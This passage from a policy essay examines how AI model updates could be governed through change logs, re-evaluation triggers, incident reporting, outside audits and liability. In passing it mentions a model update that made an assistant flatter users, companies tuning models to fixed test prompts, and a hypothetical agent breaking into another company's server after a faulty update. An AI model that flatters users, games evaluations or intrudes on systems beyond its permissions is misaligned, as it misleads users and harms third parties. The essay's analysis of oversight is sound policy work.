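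*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) gives an example of exaggerated claims. Sellers of legal research tools advertised them as free of hallucinations because of how they were built, but a later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17 percent of queries.

But a narrow claim can be true and still be of little use to a regulator deciding whether to allow a release. The regulator needs to know about the live system and its millions of users, and may learn very little about either from 520 refusals. Narrowing the claim makes it clear what evidence is missing but does not supply it.

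#### Triggers for disclosure and re-evaluation

Abraham and Bucknall want to replace vague terms like "material change" with three kinds of trigger, each with its own duty.

| Trigger | What sets it off | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large enough change in benchmark scores or refusals, or a new dangerous capability | Full re-evaluation |
| Drift | Answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move beyond a set threshold | Updated documentation |
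| Component | Any change to system prompts, filters, retrieval, routing, tools, tokenisers or the computation allowed per answer | A logged disclosure within a fixed period |

The component trigger avoids the circularity described above because it depends on what the operator did, not on what its tests found. The operator would log the line "Be encouraging about the user's plans" whether or not anyone expected it to matter. If users later complained, investigators could compare the date of the change with the start of the complaints. That would have helped with Claude Code, where three overlapping changes looked like one general decline.

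However, the list omits sampling code and the small programs that do a model's arithmetic, so it would not have covered the change that made Claude drop its most likely token.

Ferrario and Hatherley argue that telling users about every change would overload them with trivial information and disrupt their work. They also reject disclosing nothing, and they reject halting updates because a system that never changes gradually stops fitting the world around it. They propose disclosure thresholds that depend on who needs the information. The two proposals are compatible if regulators and researchers get the full log and users hear only about changes that should affect how much they trust the system.

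Abraham and Bucknall present their numerical thresholds only as illustrations and leave open which behaviours should count. They expect companies to optimise for the fixed prompts while behaviour on other prompts drifts. Changing the prompts regularly, or letting qualified outsiders keep some of them secret, would reduce this problem but not remove it.

Outsiders would also need permission to test. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for good-faith benchmarking. They note that in July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its API under a clause about competing products, and that press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

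#### Renewing only the evidence that a change affects

An operator could work out which parts of its safety argument an update has weakened, instead of repeating every test or none. To do this, Reynolds breaks the path from a test score to a decision into separate inferences and asks what supports each one. He then checks whether neighbouring inferences concern the same object, population, conditions, outcome and period. Two sound studies can still fail to connect, for example because one measured a bare model and the other a finished product.

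Reynolds does not write about updates specifically, but his method suits them. A simplified version might look like this:

| Inference | Changes that weaken it |
|---|---|
| The test results describe the current weights | Further training, quantisation |
| The live product behaves as the model did in the tests | A new system prompt, harness, filter or serving program |
| The test prompts resemble what users ask | A new tool, a new group of users |
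| The remaining failures are tolerable | Weaker monitoring, greater capabilities |

After a prompt edit, the operator could keep its evidence about the knowledge stored in the weights and gather new evidence about how the product behaves. This would take much less time than a full assessment. The certificates for declared changes described earlier could support some of these inferences, though not yet for open-ended chat.

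The method would also have exposed a weakness in the Claude Code case, where test results from the API were valid for the API but did not apply to a product with a faulty harness.

Some evidence would still be missing, because the audit identifies unsupported inferences but cannot supply the studies that would support them. No single organisation holds all the evidence either, since developers know how they trained and tested a model, while the companies that build on it know how people use it. The operator also has to judge which inferences an update affects, and can misjudge this. For example, Anthropic saw its load-balancing change of 29 August 2025 as routine, so it probably would not have renewed any evidence because of it.

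#### Incident reporting

Reporting rules apply to harm that has already happened, so they don't depend on anyone having thought of the right test. The Code's deadlines start when a developer learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved in an incident. The developer then has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. It must describe the chain of events, analyze the root cause and state what it intends to do. California normally allows 15 days for a critical safety incident, and New York will allow 72 hours.

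The Code acknowledges that a company cannot reconstruct an incident if it has lost or overwritten the records. This is another reason to log small changes, since an investigator would need to know which prompt, filter and serving program were live at the time.

The Code also lists an incident involving a "similar model" among the grounds for updating a Model Report. In principle, a reported failure at OpenAI could therefore oblige Google to look for the same fault.

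The weakness is the reporting threshold, which none of the eleven incidents listed earlier would clearly have met at the time. GPT-4o's flattery might have met it if someone had linked it to a death, but such a link can take months to establish, and the operator withdrew the update within days. Regulators could learn more from near misses, which the Code requires developers to consider but not to report individually.

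#### Outside audits

In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders that audits of advanced models must be mandatory and independent, and that the government must set the safety standards. They argued that voluntary transparency reveals only what companies allow. METR's review supports them on the value of access, because seeing the withheld examples changed METR's view of Anthropic's monitoring. The review also shows that an auditor can read the evidence closely and still be unable to rule out a problem.

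Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. They also report that California officials have proposed independent monitors for the laboratories.

There is more disagreement about who should do the work. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that supports the FRONTIER Act, argues that fixed rules cannot keep up with the technology. He favours a competitive market of independent verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes, according to Capitol Releases. Such a market could grow quickly and develop better methods, but verifiers may be lenient to win developers' business.

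The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) questions whether private assessors are needed. It suggests that, with only about five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of assessors. It also warns that a check before release is effective only if the testing agency has enough staff and tools to keep up. It discusses frontier releases, and testing updates as well would add far more work. Demand has already outgrown capacity at Europe's medical certification bodies, causing a backlog.

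Timing limits audits as well. The three Claude Code problems began and ended within 47 days, so an annual audit could easily have missed all of them. Regular audits are better suited to checking how a company handles updates: who can change a prompt, which tests each kind of change requires, and whether staff can stop a release. An auditor checking these things might have noticed in early 2025 that OpenAI's testers could not block a model that felt wrong to them. An auditor could also have asked why one person at xAI could change Grok's prompt without review.

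#### Liability

Courts can hold a company liable for harm without deciding in advance which updates needed testing, so the company has a reason to examine any change that might prove costly, even if no law requires a test. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That would include an agent breaking into another company's server after a faulty update.

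A person who made a bad decision based on flattering advice would have a much harder case. She is a user, not a third party, and she would have to show that the update caused her loss. For that she would need to know which version answered her, and chatbot operators do not disclose this. A public log of changes would therefore make liability more effective. The threat of lawsuits would give companies a reason to keep their own records in order, but it could also make them reluctant to publish frank accounts of their mistakes, which are the source of much of what outsiders know about failed updates.

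The Institute for Security and Technology believes that liability for severe harms, without a blanket exemption, would give other safety duties real consequences. It criticises the plan it reviewed for stating this as a single principle and leaving the workable standard for later. That standard would have to specify, among other things, whether passing an evaluation counts as a defence. Companies would have little reason to look for faults that the required tests cannot detect if a pass were a complete defence, and less reason to test thoroughly if it counted for nothing. A court could instead treat the pass as evidence of reasonable care, and ask whether the test covered the version and the kind of failure that caused the harm.

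Even under a well-drafted standard, the threat of a lawsuit deters a company less as the possible damage grows beyond what the company owns, because it cannot pay for the excess. For harms that large, a regulator has to be able to stop an update before release.
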